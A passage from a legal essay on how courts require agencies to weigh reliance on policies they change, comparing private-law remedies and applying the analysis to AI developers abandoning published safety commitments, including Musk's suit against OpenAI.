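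The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2022, holding that the lower court had misread the immigration statute and had wrongly refused to treat a second memorandum, which DHS issued in October 2021, as a new decision that courts could review. The reversal was not based on the Fifth Circuit's treatment of reliance. In the second memorandum, DHS had briefly discussed the states' reliance and given it little weight because the program had been short-lived and had covered only a small share of migrants. Vester thinks this discussion was more than enough, but the trial judge did not and ruled for the states again later in 2022.

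Another Texas trial judge set aside DHS's priorities for immigration arrests in 2022, partly because DHS had not considered the states' reliance on mandatory detention. The Supreme Court reversed in 2023 because the states lacked standing. Neither reversal decided whether a state can have a serious reliance interest in how the federal government treats other people.

### Food assistance, a sailors' union and the census timetable

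States can have a stronger claim when they help run the program. In *District of Columbia v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2020), a federal trial court in Washington set aside a rule that would have made it harder for states to waive work requirements for food assistance where jobs were scarce. The court wrote that states, their agencies and others had "long relied" on the earlier policies to provide food aid, so the department should have considered less drastic changes. The Biden administration dropped the government's appeal in 2021.

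The Agriculture Department had dealt directly with the states for years and had granted them the waivers, so the states' claim could pass Damon-Feng's filter, though Texas's claim against DHS probably would not. The people who stood to lose food aid were benefit recipients and had far less influence than a state government. A court could therefore have required the department to consider their interests without relying on the disputed passage in *Regents*.

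In *International Organization of Masters v. NLRB* (2023), the D.C. Circuit overturned a National Labor Relations Board decision because it did not acknowledge a union's reliance on the board's earlier policy. The union had bargained for ships' deck officers for decades. In 2017 and 2018, the shipowners refused its requests for information that it believed they owed it under their contract. The board, which enforces collective bargaining law, sided with the shipowners because they believed the officers were supervisors, whom the law does not protect. Under the earlier policy, the shipowners could have refused on that ground only if the officers actually were supervisors. The court warned that the new approach could destabilize existing bargaining relationships.

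Vester classes the union as a regulatory beneficiary because the law places duties on employers for the benefit of workers and unions. But the union was also directly involved, since it had a contract with the shipowners and had itself brought the complaint to the board. Its claim rested on a right to bargain that the board had enforced, so its reliance should count under Damon-Feng's approach as well as Vester's.

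The case also shows a problem with Vester's requirement that many people share the reliance. The contract seems to have covered only a small fleet, so he cites another maritime agreement, covering more than 250,000 seafarers, to show how many people such contracts can affect. But the union would have lost just as much if no other union had been in its position. The number of people affected should influence how much weight the agency gives their reliance, but a large loss to a single union or company can still be serious.

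His requirement of concreteness led to an odd result in a dispute over the 2020 census schedule. In April 2020 the Commerce Department announced that it would extend the count because of the pandemic, and in August it shortened the schedule. Cities and public-interest groups that had advertised the longer schedule sued. A federal judge in California, Lucy Koh, ruled for them, partly because the department had ignored their reliance, and the Ninth Circuit largely agreed. The Supreme Court put her order on hold that October without explaining why.

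Vester accepts the cities' claim because they used census data to plan services and allocate money, but he doubts the groups' claim because they had no property-like interest in the schedule. Yet the groups had acted directly on the department's announcement, and the change made their advertising wrong. The cities' wider complaint was that a rushed count would produce bad data, which would have harmed them even if the department had never announced a longer schedule. The groups could therefore show more easily that they had relied on the policy, though the cities probably had more at stake.

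### The argument for including third parties

The case for requiring agencies to consider third parties rests on three premises:

1. If an agency can foresee that people outside a program will lose something because they relied on it, that loss is relevant to whether and how to end the program.
2. The agency can consider such losses without an unreasonable amount of work.
3. Agencies will tend to overlook these losses unless courts insist.

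Arbitrary-and-capricious review supports the foreseeability premise, because an agency must consider the important aspects of a problem, and a loss can be important whoever bears it. But almost any effect looks foreseeable if a court describes it broadly enough. DHS could foresee that a DACA recipient would rent an apartment, that her landlord would take out a loan and that his bank would count on the payments. Foreseeing that a policy change will cost people money is also different from foreseeing that they acted because of the old policy. DHS could predict that Texas would issue more driver's licenses without knowing whether the state had relied on the old policy. The premise is sound if the agency had reason to expect people to act on the policy, as DHS did with employers who checked work permits.

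The main objection to the claim that agencies can manage this work is that too many people may be affected. A major policy may indirectly help millions of people, and the memorandum ending it may be only a few pages long. But an agency can consider people in groups. When the EPA reaffirmed the need for limits on mercury from power plants in 2023, it discussed the reliance of utilities, states and electricity customers without examining each customer's bills. But the EPA wanted to keep those limits, so considering reliance supported its position. An agency that wants to end a policy has less reason to look for people who depend on it, and a court may always find a group it missed. It would help if agencies had to investigate only groups that were obvious or had come forward.

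There is good evidence that agencies hear more from the companies they regulate than from those companies' customers and workers. Vester cites a study of the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. Financial firms had 351 meetings with federal agencies about the rule, while groups likely to oppose the firms had 31. The threat of losing in court gives agencies a reason to listen to customers and workers too.

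But political opponents can use the same threat to block change, and state governments are well placed to do so. They have their own lawyers, and the Fifth Circuit gave Texas "special solicitude" when deciding whether it had standing. Damon-Feng warns that states can use reliance claims to effectively veto federal policy. Vester answers that agencies only have to consider reliance and can do so briefly, as DHS did in October 2021. Vester is right about the legal duty but understates how much a lawsuit can achieve. A court order still required DHS to run Remain in Mexico while it appealed, even though DHS had twice decided to end the program and had explained its second decision.

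Excluding all third parties would prevent such cases, but it would also exclude hospitals and schools with genuine losses. A better safeguard would be to require third parties to show what they did because of the policy. A hospital could produce its training bills. Texas could have named a program it funded only because it expected fewer migrants, but neither court required it to.

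## What weighing reliance requires, and what it cannot prevent

Once an agency has worked out whose reliance it must consider, it has to explain its reasoning when it announces the change. The Supreme Court set out three steps for this in *Regents* but did not say how much an agency had to write. That decision and later ones suggest that an adequate explanation contains:

- a finding on who relied on the policy and what they did because of it;
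- a judgment of how much weight their reliance deserves;
- the transition measures the agency considered, such as a delay or an exemption;
- a reason for the outcome, including why the change is worth the losses that remain.

If an agency says only that it considered all reliance interests and found them outweighed, a court has almost nothing to check, because the agency could use the same sentence to withdraw an overtime letter or end an immigration program. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, complained after *Regents* that many of the first Trump administration's environmental rollbacks contained little more than "conclusory analysis of reliance interests".

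### One sentence about a 30-year practice

Since 1992, drug makers that want Medicaid and Medicare Part B to cover their products have had to sell them at a discount to safety-net hospitals, which serve poor and rural communities. Hospitals received the discount when they bought the drugs. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal health agency, announced a pilot program that would let nine manufacturers charge the wholesale price for certain drugs and refund the difference later. Its apparent purpose was to stop manufacturers from having to give two discounts on the same sale.

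The hospitals would in effect be making the manufacturers an interest-free loan. Many had less than 11 days' worth of cash, and they presented evidence that the program would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A federal judge in Maine blocked the program in December 2025. The government asked the First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to suspend his order, and the court refused in *American Hospital Association v. Kennedy* (2026).

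Both sides agreed that the hospitals' reliance was significant. But as evidence that HRSA had considered it, the government could point only to a sentence acknowledging that rebates "could fundamentally shift how the 340B Program has operated for over 30 years". The court called this "unquestionably true" but found that it did not show whether HRSA had considered how the shift would affect hospitals. HRSA had also admitted that it was still examining their extra administrative costs. One of its officials later filed a declaration defending the program, but the trial judge disregarded most of it as an after-the-fact explanation. The appeals court thought the judge was probably right, for the same reason that the Supreme Court had disregarded most of the Nielsen memorandum on DACA.

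Five days after the ruling, the Justice Department told the court that the parties were discussing sending the matter back to HRSA for reconsideration, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *First Circuit Denies Stay of 340B Rebate Pilot Injunction* (2026).

### An explanation that a court accepted

Four months earlier, the same court had accepted a fuller explanation for a much harsher change. *Doe v. Noem* (1st Cir. 2025) concerned immigration parole, which lets noncitizens enter the country temporarily without formal admission. Between October 2022 and January 2025, DHS had granted parole for up to two years to about 532,000 people from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela. In March 2025 it ended these programs and canceled existing grants on 30 days' notice. Even Duke's rescission of DACA had let recipients keep their status until it expired.

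DHS discussed several groups separately, including sponsors and applicants who were still waiting, people with permission to travel, and parolees already in the country. It acknowledged that parolees had left home, paid for travel, found housing and built community ties. But it gave their reliance little weight because parole was discretionary and temporary, and DHS had warned them it could end their parole at any time.

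DHS also considered letting existing grants of parole run out, or giving more than 30 days' notice. It rejected both because it believed it could not use expedited removal, a faster deportation procedure, against former parolees who had been in the country more than two years. The ordinary procedure would add to the backlog in the immigration courts. DHS also argued that the programs had not improved border security.

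A federal judge in Massachusetts had blocked the cancellations, partly because she thought DHS had misread the law and could not use expedited removal against anyone who had ever received parole. The First Circuit found both her reading and DHS's plausible and set her order aside. It had "no doubt" that many parolees had planned their lives around the full two years, but DHS had considered this and given reasons for its decision. The challengers' disagreement with the weight DHS gave that reliance was not enough to sustain the order.

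Neither ruling was final. The parolees had to make a strong showing that they would win, while in the hospital case that burden fell on the government. Still, two of the three judges sat on both panels, so the results probably differed more because of what the agencies had written than because of the judges' general views on reliance.

### A longer explanation that failed

In December 2025 DHS gave a very similar explanation when it ended parole programs for people waiting to join relatives in the United States. In *Doe v. Noem*, Judge Indira Talwani (2026), whose earlier order the First Circuit had set aside, blocked the cancellation of existing grants. About 14,000 people had come under the newer of these programs. For each of them, a relative who was a citizen or permanent resident had first obtained approval of a family immigration petition, and the government had then invited that relative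 to apply for parole on the person's behalf.

DHS again acknowledged the costs of moving and settling in the United States, and it mentioned parolees' employers and landlords. It exempted people who had already applied for permanent residence. But Talwani found that DHS had overlooked what parolees gave up in their home countries. One woman had sold her car and apartment in Colombia and left university. A family from Guatemala had sold their house and bookstore. DHS had not considered how they could go back, although the government had told them it expected them to apply for green cards when their visas became available.

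Talwani also found that DHS had overstated its reasons for canceling parole. DHS cited an audit as evidence of fraud. The audit had found more than 700 sponsorship requests in the names of dead people, about half of them confirmed. But DHS did not put the audit in the record, and nothing linked those requests to anyone who had received parole. DHS also argued that it had vetted people too lightly under the newer programs, but it canceled parole under the older programs too, which had required interviews.

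This was another preliminary ruling, and Talwani examined DHS's reasons more closely than the First Circuit had in 2025. Her point about what parolees had given up is convincing because these families had been preparing to move permanently, so DHS could not assume that an explanation written for people with two-year permits also applied to them. Her second point follows from *State Farm*, since an agency without evidence for its competing concerns cannot reasonably say that they outweigh people's reliance.

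### A worked example

Suppose an agency has long allowed an industrial process and now wants to ban it. Four years ago, relying on that policy, 1,000 firms each spent $2 million on equipment that lasts ten years and has no other use. If the equipment loses value evenly, the firms together have $1.2 billion left to recover, or $1.2 million each. The ban would produce net benefits of $250 million a year, not counting the loss on the stranded equipment.

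The firms ask for a three-year delay, which would let them use the equipment for three-tenths of its life and save them $600 million. But the delay would forgo three years of benefits, worth $750 million. That is $150 million more than the firms would save, so the agency may refuse the delay if it gives its reasons. It could acknowledge that the firms bought the equipment because of its policy, estimate their losses, and explain that a delay would cost the public more than it would save the firms. A few paragraphs might be enough, and the firms would then lose the full $1.2 billion.

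Suppose the ban would produce only $150 million a year in benefits. The same delay would still save $600 million but forgo only $450 million, so it would be worth granting. If the agency refused the delay as too expensive, it would contradict its own figures, and a court could set the decision aside. The agency might have another reason to refuse, such as harm to health that its estimate had left out, but it would have to state it.

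The table gives totals, in millions of dollars and ignoring interest, for the six years the equipment has left. After that, the benefits are the same under every option.

| Option | Stranded cost | Benefit at $250 million a year | Net | Benefit at $150 million a year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban now | 1,200 | 1,500 | +300 | 900 | −300 |
| Ban after three years | 600 | 750 | +150 | 450 | −150 |
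| Ban after six years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban now, but exempt 200 small firms | 960 | 1,425 | +465 | 855 | −105 |

Each year of delay saves $200 million, so delay is worthwhile only if the ban's annual benefit is less than that. On these figures alone, the agency should either act at once or wait the full six years. A three-year compromise makes sense only if something changes in the meantime, such as replacement equipment becoming cheaper.

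The last row assumes that 200 small firms account for 5 percent of the ban's benefits. If those benefits total $250 million a year, exempting the firms until their equipment wears out would save $240 million and forgo $75 million in benefits. An agency could therefore be right to refuse a general delay and still miss a better option. It need not examine every possible exemption, but ignoring one that the small firms had proposed would be risky.

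The calculation also treats a dollar lost by a firm as equal to a dollar gained by the public. If 50 million people shared the $250 million, each would gain $5 a year, while each firm would lose $1.2 million and some might close. An agency could reasonably grant the three-year delay for that reason, but it could also reasonably refuse. In the parole cases, the agency could not have done the calculation properly, because nobody can put a reliable dollar value on an abandoned degree or a separated family.

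### Why courts impose the duty

People can plan and invest with more confidence if officials have to consider those plans before changing a policy. Vester cites the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who approve of administrative law's traditional concern for regulated parties' reliance and treat it as part of what they call the morality of administrative law. But in 2015 they also criticized the D.C. Circuit for departing from the APA to protect regulated companies.

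Margulies's *The DACA Case* defends *Regents* on the basis of stewardship, the idea that officials hold power in trust for the public. A trustee may be entitled to sell a house, but should first find out whether the trust's beneficiaries live there. This argument supports a duty to investigate and explain, but it does not show how much the agency should sacrifice to protect people who relied on its policy.

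William Buzbee's *The Tethered President* (2018) defends the wider set of rules that make agencies explain inconsistency. As Bressman and Stack describe it, Buzbee was responding to the suggestion that agencies act on a "whim", particularly at a president's direction, and showed that they face many legal constraints. An agency that has to address its earlier findings and the people who relied on them will find it harder to reverse a policy merely because a new president dislikes it, though it may also learn to write better justifications for decisions it has already made.

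### Objections and replies

Cristina Rodríguez argues that the demand for rigorous explanation rests partly on "fictions" that can obstruct democratic change. An agency may reverse a policy mainly because voters elected a president with different priorities, and a long technical explanation can hide that. But under *Fox*, an agency may prefer a new policy without proving that it is better, so officials can state their priorities openly. If they also say who will bear the losses, voters can better judge those officials. This reply does not address delay. Litigation kept DACA in place for the rest of President Trump's first term, and a president who offers a new explanation after an election does not get that time back.

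According to Vester, GianCarlo Canaparo thinks *Regents* restrains the executive branch too much. His concern is inertia, since an agency may leave a bad policy alone if changing it takes more work than keeping it. Bressman and Stack's study does not settle whether this happens, because reversals could be rare due to either inertia or healthy stability, and most of the period studied came before *Regents*.

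Yeatman predicted in *Taking a Hard Look at DHS v. Regents* (2020) that the government would start to lose more often. Yeatman cited Vermeule's finding, published by 2016, that agencies had won 92 percent of the time under arbitrary-and-capricious review. Vester reports that lower courts now frequently second-guess policy changes. That is consistent with the prediction, but a count of wins and losses since 2020 would be better evidence.

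Zachary Price criticized *Regents* the day after the decision, writing that it seemed designed "for one day and case only", and called for principles that apply equally to both parties' administrations. Courts soon applied the decision to the Biden administration, as in the dispute over Remain in Mexico. Ending a policy can still require more explanation than starting it. DHS created DACA with a short memorandum but needed a fuller explanation to rescind it. That difference is justified to the extent that people came to rely on the policy after it began, since nobody had planned around DACA before it was announced.

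Daniel Deacon considers *Regents* a "straightforward" application of earlier decisions and cautions courts against making agencies consider modifying a program instead of ending it. He is right that an agency should not have to design a new program every time it wants to end an old one. But a delay or a limited exemption does not require a new program and may reduce the losses the agency has to weigh. A sensible rule would require agencies to address these options when people propose them or when they are obvious.

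In *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears*, Mendelson sees the duty to weigh reliance as one of several doctrines through which the Supreme Court has made policy change harder. She objects that the Court invented the duty without basing it on the statutes that agencies carry out. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), by contrast, the Court based the Environmental Protection Agency's duty to consider the cost of limiting mercury from power plants on the words "appropriate and necessary" in the statute. Mendelson also argues that agencies cannot easily predict which kinds of reliance will matter, especially since *Regents* added marriages, education and tax revenue to the economic interests in earlier cases.

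The best reply to her first point is that losses from reliance are often part of the cost of a change, so a statute that makes cost relevant usually makes those losses relevant too. This reply fails if Congress told an agency to set a standard on health grounds alone. The agency might then be acting unlawfully if it weakened the standard because of stranded equipment, although it might still be able to consider that equipment when deciding when the standard takes effect.

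Her concern about unpredictability is harder to dismiss. Ginsburg's suggestion in *Encino* that agencies owe only brief answers to vague claims would help only if people can comment. Even when an agency can withdraw guidance without asking for comments, it could invite them for 30 days. This would take little effort and help the agency learn who had relied on the guidance.

### Rewarding people who lock a policy in

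Protecting reliance may also encourage people to make a policy expensive to reverse. Mendelson cites Randy Kozel's work on how judicial protection of reliance can distort investment. In the example, suppose that another 500 firms rush to buy the same equipment after the agency proposes the ban, and that their equipment would lose $100 million in value each year. If the ban's benefits stayed at $250 million a year, a three-year delay would now save $900 million and forgo $750 million, so purchases made after the warning would make the delay worthwhile when it had not been before.

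The agency can prevent this by giving those purchases no weight, because the firms knew about the proposed ban when they bought the equipment. The agency will have more difficulty with firms that invested before the proposal, partly to make a ban less likely. Their purchases may look like ordinary ones, and an agency can prove dates much more easily than motives. Outgoing officials can create the same problem by approving permits shortly before they leave.

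But the duty to consider reliance gives firms less incentive to rely on a policy than a right to compensation would. The firms could buy equipment without worrying about a ban if the government had to repay them. Because it only has to consider their losses, they may still lose everything and have good reason to be careful.

### When the agency has explained itself

An agency that explains its decision can still impose the whole loss, as it could on the firms in the example. Parolees from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela faced a similar loss. The Supreme Court had let DHS cancel their parole while the case continued, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets First Circuit Win on Migrant Parole Terminations* (2025) reported that the First Circuit's ruling strengthened the legal basis for doing so. The First Circuit acknowledged that parolees had less than a month to choose between leaving,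 perhaps for a dangerous country and without their families, and staying without legal status or permission to work. But it held that this harm could not justify blocking the cancellations unless the parolees also had a strong legal claim. President Trump had ordered DHS to end the programs two months before it published its discussion of reliance, so weighing reliance was never likely to save them.

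The safety-net hospitals fared better, largely because HRSA had written almost nothing about them. They kept their upfront discounts for now, but HRSA could still adopt the rebate program if it explained why the benefits justified the cost to the hospitals.

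## How private law protects reliance on a company's promise

The Administrative Procedure Act binds only agencies, so a company can abandon a published policy without considering who had relied on it. But it may have to pay someone who did, if that person has a contract or can use one of the rules that protect reliance without a contract.

### What a broken promise costs

The term "reliance interest" became common largely through contract law. In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), the legal scholar Lon Fuller and his student William Perdue asked what courts try to repair when they award money for a broken promise.

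Suppose an AI developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new version of its model before release. A software company spends $400,000 building a product on the model for hospitals, which insist on such testing. It expects to recover that cost and make $1 million in profit. The developer then drops the testing, the hospitals cancel their orders and the product is worthless. Of the $400,000, the software company had paid $50,000 to the developer as a set-up fee. Fuller and Perdue's analysis gives three ways to measure what the developer owes:

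- Restitution would return the $50,000 that the developer received.
- Reliance damages would put the software company back where it was before the promise, which takes $400,000.
- Expectation damages would put it where it would have been if the developer had kept the promise. That takes $1.4 million, to cover the cost and the lost profit.

Fuller and Perdue thought restitution had the strongest moral claim, because the developer has gained what the customer lost, and expectation the weakest, because it gives the customer something it never had. Yet courts ordinarily award expectation damages for breach of contract. Fuller and Perdue explained this partly by the difficulty of proving reliance losses, which include opportunities people gave up. If the software company had turned down another developer's model that would have earned it $900,000, its true reliance loss would be $1.3 million,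 almost as much as its expectation loss. But few companies could prove how much they would have earned from a deal they never made.

The duty that binds agencies concerns reliance in this narrower sense, not expectation.

### Enforcing a promise without a contract

A contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something. Promissory estoppel can enforce a promise without an exchange if someone foreseeably relied on it to their cost. Its standard form is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 90:

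- someone must have made a promise;
- they should reasonably have expected it to lead the recipient or a third person to act, or to hold back from acting;
- it must have had that effect;
- enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice.

A court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", which lets it award the $400,000 and refuse the lost profit.

*Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a California case, shows how private law normally protects reliance on a promise. A building contractor used a paving company's price of about $7,100 to calculate his own bid for a school project. He won the project, but the paving company said it had made a mistake and refused to do the work for that price. The contractor had to pay someone else about $10,900. He and the paving company had no contract when it backed out, but the court made the company pay the difference because it had reason to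 expect him to use its price in his bid.

A published safety commitment is much harder to enforce this way. The software company would first have to show that the developer made a promise rather than describing its current practice or its hopes. California courts require the promise to be clear and unambiguous. "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it" could qualify, while "we aim to have our models tested" probably could not. If the document also says that the developer may amend it, the company could still rely on the developer to follow it until it is amended, but would have difficulty arguing that the developer had promised never to change it.

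The company would also have to show that it knew of the commitment and acted because of it. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to the government despite a privacy policy on its website, and some passengers sued for breach of contract. In 2004, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the claim, partly because the passengers had not alleged that they read the policy. He also thought that a company's broad statements of policy do not generally create a contract.

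The software company could have a stronger claim than the passengers. Its engineers may have cited the testing promise in their planning documents, and its hospital contracts may have required it to use a tested model. Its claim would be stronger still if one of the developer's salespeople had repeated the promise in an email, since the developer could then hardly deny that it expected this customer to rely on it. But a business customer usually signs a contract too. If that contract lists the services the developer will provide and excludes earlier assurances, a court will probably hold the company to it. A customer who depends on a safety commitment should therefore have it written into the contract.

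### Musk's claim against OpenAI

Elon Musk could point to an unusually large amount of reliance when he tried to enforce OpenAI's early promises. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. In his *Complaint* (2024), filed in a California state court that February, he claimed that OpenAI's leaders had promised him that it would remain a nonprofit developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and that it would share its technology openly unless safety considerations outweighed openness.

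Musk's promissory estoppel claim followed section 90 closely. He alleged that the founders made these promises to get his money and time, that they expected him to rely on them, and that he did. OpenAI had then licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft and stopped publishing how its models worked. He asked the court to enforce the promises or at least order OpenAI to return his contributions.

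The documents Musk attached supported one promise more strongly than the other. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which gave OpenAI broad discretion. The certificate made a firmer commitment about OpenAI's property, which it "irrevocably dedicated" to the organization's charitable purposes, although this did not clearly rule out a for-profit subsidiary.

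No court decided whether these statements amounted to enforceable promises. Musk withdrew the state case and that August filed a federal *Complaint* (2024), whose first claim was promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss his claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By the time the trial opened that spring, only his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained (Fortune, 2026).

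Those two claims are more about what OpenAI did with the donations and what its leaders gained than about what Musk lost by trusting them. The remedy he sought reflects this. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he asked for more than $130 billion, over 3,000 times what he had given, to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. He also asked the court to remove two of OpenAI's leaders and unwind its restructuring. OpenAI answered that his donations had come with no commitment that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company at various points.

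On May 18, 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021 and had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim was too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission.

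Musk asked the judge to enter a final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. As of August 2026, she had not entered one and he had not filed an appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. In July, the judge had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate all the claims that had not reached a final judgment (MLex, 2026).

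The outcome shows a risk of relying on a commitment that a company weakens gradually. A customer may tolerate several small changes in the hope that the company will keep the rest of its promise. By the time the company abandons the promise altogether, a court may find that the customer should have sued over an earlier change.

### A job-security policy that an employer could end

The closest private counterpart to an agency's rescission of a policy is the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain them and move them to other management positions if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy as long as there was "no change that will materially affect" its business plan.

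In January 1990 Pacific Bell's chief executive warned managers that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 the company announced it would end the policy on April 1, 1992, to gain flexibility and compete better. It introduced a new layoff policy with severance pay, and improved the pensions of managers who stayed.

Sixty former managers sued, and a federal trial court ruled for the eight who had not signed away their claims. It held that Pacific Bell could not end the policy until the change the company had described occurred. The company had chosen not to try to prove that the change had occurred. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court to decide the question of state law.

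The California court ruled for Pacific Bell by four votes to three. Both sides agreed that the policy had become part of the managers' contracts, because the company had offered job security and the managers had accepted by continuing to work. But the majority held that an employer may end such a policy on its own if the policy has no definite duration and the employer meets these requirements:

- **Reasonable time.** The policy must have lasted long enough for employees to benefit from it. Pacific Bell's had lasted about six years.
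- **Reasonable notice.** The managers had about half a year's formal notice, besides the warning in 1990, and the court considered this more than enough.
- **Vested benefits.** The employer may not interfere with benefits that employees have already earned, such as a pension. Job security was not one of them.

The court did not set a minimum number of years or months. It also rejected the argument that a promise the company could withdraw was not a promise. Pacific Bell had to follow the policy while it was in force, and the managers had benefited from its protection during that time.

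The justices disagreed most sharply about the condition. The majority thought that a material change to a business plan was too vague to measure, so the policy had no definite duration. Chief Justice George objected that Pacific Bell had told managers that the phrase "truly refers to a serious financial situation" and was not an "easy out". The company had also conceded that it did not claim to have met that standard. In his view, the majority had allowed an employer to abandon a promise whenever it no longer wanted to keep it.

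George had the better argument about this policy. A court can judge whether a company is in serious financial trouble, and managers would have valued the promise most in a downturn. But the majority's rule is still the law in California, and the court found that most states that had considered the question had a similar rule. In Arizona, one of the exceptions, an employer can change a policy that has become part of its employees' contracts only if they agree to the change and get something in return.

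Under *Asmus*, if an AI developer promised its employees that they could raise safety concerns without losing their jobs, a California court might treat the promise as part of their contracts and require reasonable notice before the developer withdrew it. A court might also treat a commitment to keep a safeguard "unless competition makes it impractical" as a policy of indefinite duration, because the condition resembles Pacific Bell's. Most customers and members of the public could not use *Asmus*, however, because a safety framework is not part of any contract they have with the developer.

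*Asmus* requires less explanation from employers than *Encino* and *Regents* require from agencies. Pacific Bell did not have to consider what managers had given up because of the policy, such as job offers elsewhere, or show that its need for flexibility outweighed their losses. But a private employer cannot take away a vested benefit just by explaining why it wants to. An agency that has considered people's reliance can give them very little notice, as when DHS gave immigration parolees 30 days.

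### Deception and changes to privacy promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a company even if no customer sues. This is public enforcement, not private law, but it covers statements a company makes to everyone. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on the claim.

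The FTC would have a straightforward case if the developer in the example kept advertising outside tests after stopping them, and a harder one if the developer announced the change openly. The commission's position on privacy promises shows which changes it objects to. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this.

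The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking the original promise, and with unfairness for applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Gateway's customers could not take back information they had already handed over. The company settled in 2004, agreeing to get customers' consent before sharing the old information and to give up the $4,608 it had earned. Because it settled, no court tested the FTC's theory, but the commission has kept to it. In a 2012 report, the commission called for companies to get people's express consent before using old data in a materially different way, and in 2024 its staff warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms to allow such use.

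A change of policy is harder to challenge when the company announces it honestly and applies it only to the future. Suppose the developer announces in March that it will stop outside testing with the version it releases in June. Customers then know the truth and can look for another supplier before June. The change doesn't make the original promise deceptive, unless the developer never meant to keep it or perhaps presented it as permanent.

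Some changes fall between these cases. If the developer stops testing halfway through the year, a customer who paid for a year's service because of the testing has a complaint much like that of Gateway's customers. The software company's $400,000 is a harder case. The company had already spent the money, so three months' notice would not get it back. But the FTC developed its position for personal information that a company already held, and applying that position to money a customer had spent on the customer's own product would be a considerable step.

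Customers cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC can order a company to stop violating it, but has had fewer ways to recover money for consumers since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Many states have consumer-protection laws that let customers sue, and California's frontier AI statute places separate duties on large developers.

### Harm without a promise

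A company may also be liable for carelessness even if it promised nothing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force through negligence law, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable and not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

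By the same reasoning, a developer's old safety framework might help someone injured by its model, because it would be evidence that the developer knew of a danger and could have taken a precaution. But a company can promise more than reasonable care requires, and dropping the extra precaution would not be negligent. The injured person would also have to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm. Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would do little for the software company, which lost only money.

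### Private claims and the agency duty compared

The table sets these rules beside the duty that binds agencies.

| Rule | Who can bring a claim | What they must show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promissory estoppel | A person whom the promise led to act | A clear promise, foreseeable reliance, and injustice unless a court enforces it | Usually money, which a court may limit to the reliance loss |
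| Employment policy under *Asmus* | Employees whose contracts include the policy | The employer ended it too soon, gave too little notice or took vested benefits | Damages for breach of contract |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | A misleading and material claim, or a serious injury that consumers could not avoid | An order to stop, and in some cases money for consumers |
| Negligence | A person whom the company's carelessness injured | A lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Damages |
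| Agency's duty to consider reliance | A person with standing to challenge the agency | The agency did not adequately consider serious reliance | A court sets the change aside, and the agency may try again |

Private law mostly compensates identified people after they have suffered a loss, while the agency duty requires an official to consider everyone with serious reliance before deciding. The results can be very different. Suppose 500 small customers had each spent $20,000 because of the developer's testing promise, or $10 million in total. A lawsuit could easily cost each customer more than it recovered, and suing as a group would be difficult because each would have to prove what it knew and why it acted. The developer might therefore expect to compensate the software company, which has good records and $400,000 at stake, and ignore the 500 small customers.

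If the developer had the same duty as an agency, it would have to consider the full $10 million before it dropped the testing. It might find that continuing the tests for six months would save most of that money at little cost. But it could instead explain why it needed to stop at once, and then it would owe the small customers and the software company nothing under that duty.

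## Which groups that relied on an AI developer's safety commitments should count

If an AI developer had to consider reliance before weakening a safety commitment, it would first have to decide whose reliance counts. Customers who each spent $20,000 because of a promise of outside testing are an easy case. Harder cases include a government that put off a law, an engineer who turned down another job and a citizen who merely felt safer. No court has applied government agencies' duty to consider reliance to a developer, and critics who name people who relied on safety commitments have not ranked those people's claims. Any ranking therefore extends agency law by analogy.

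Four questions help compare the groups: what did the developer tell them, what did they do because of it, what would they lose if the commitment were weakened, and could they have protected themselves? The last question matters more with a company than with an agency, because a customer can ask a developer for a contract or choose another supplier, but a car dealer cannot negotiate its own overtime law. The quality of the evidence also matters, since some people have publicly described what they did because of a commitment, while others only seem likely to have relied on one.

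### Governments

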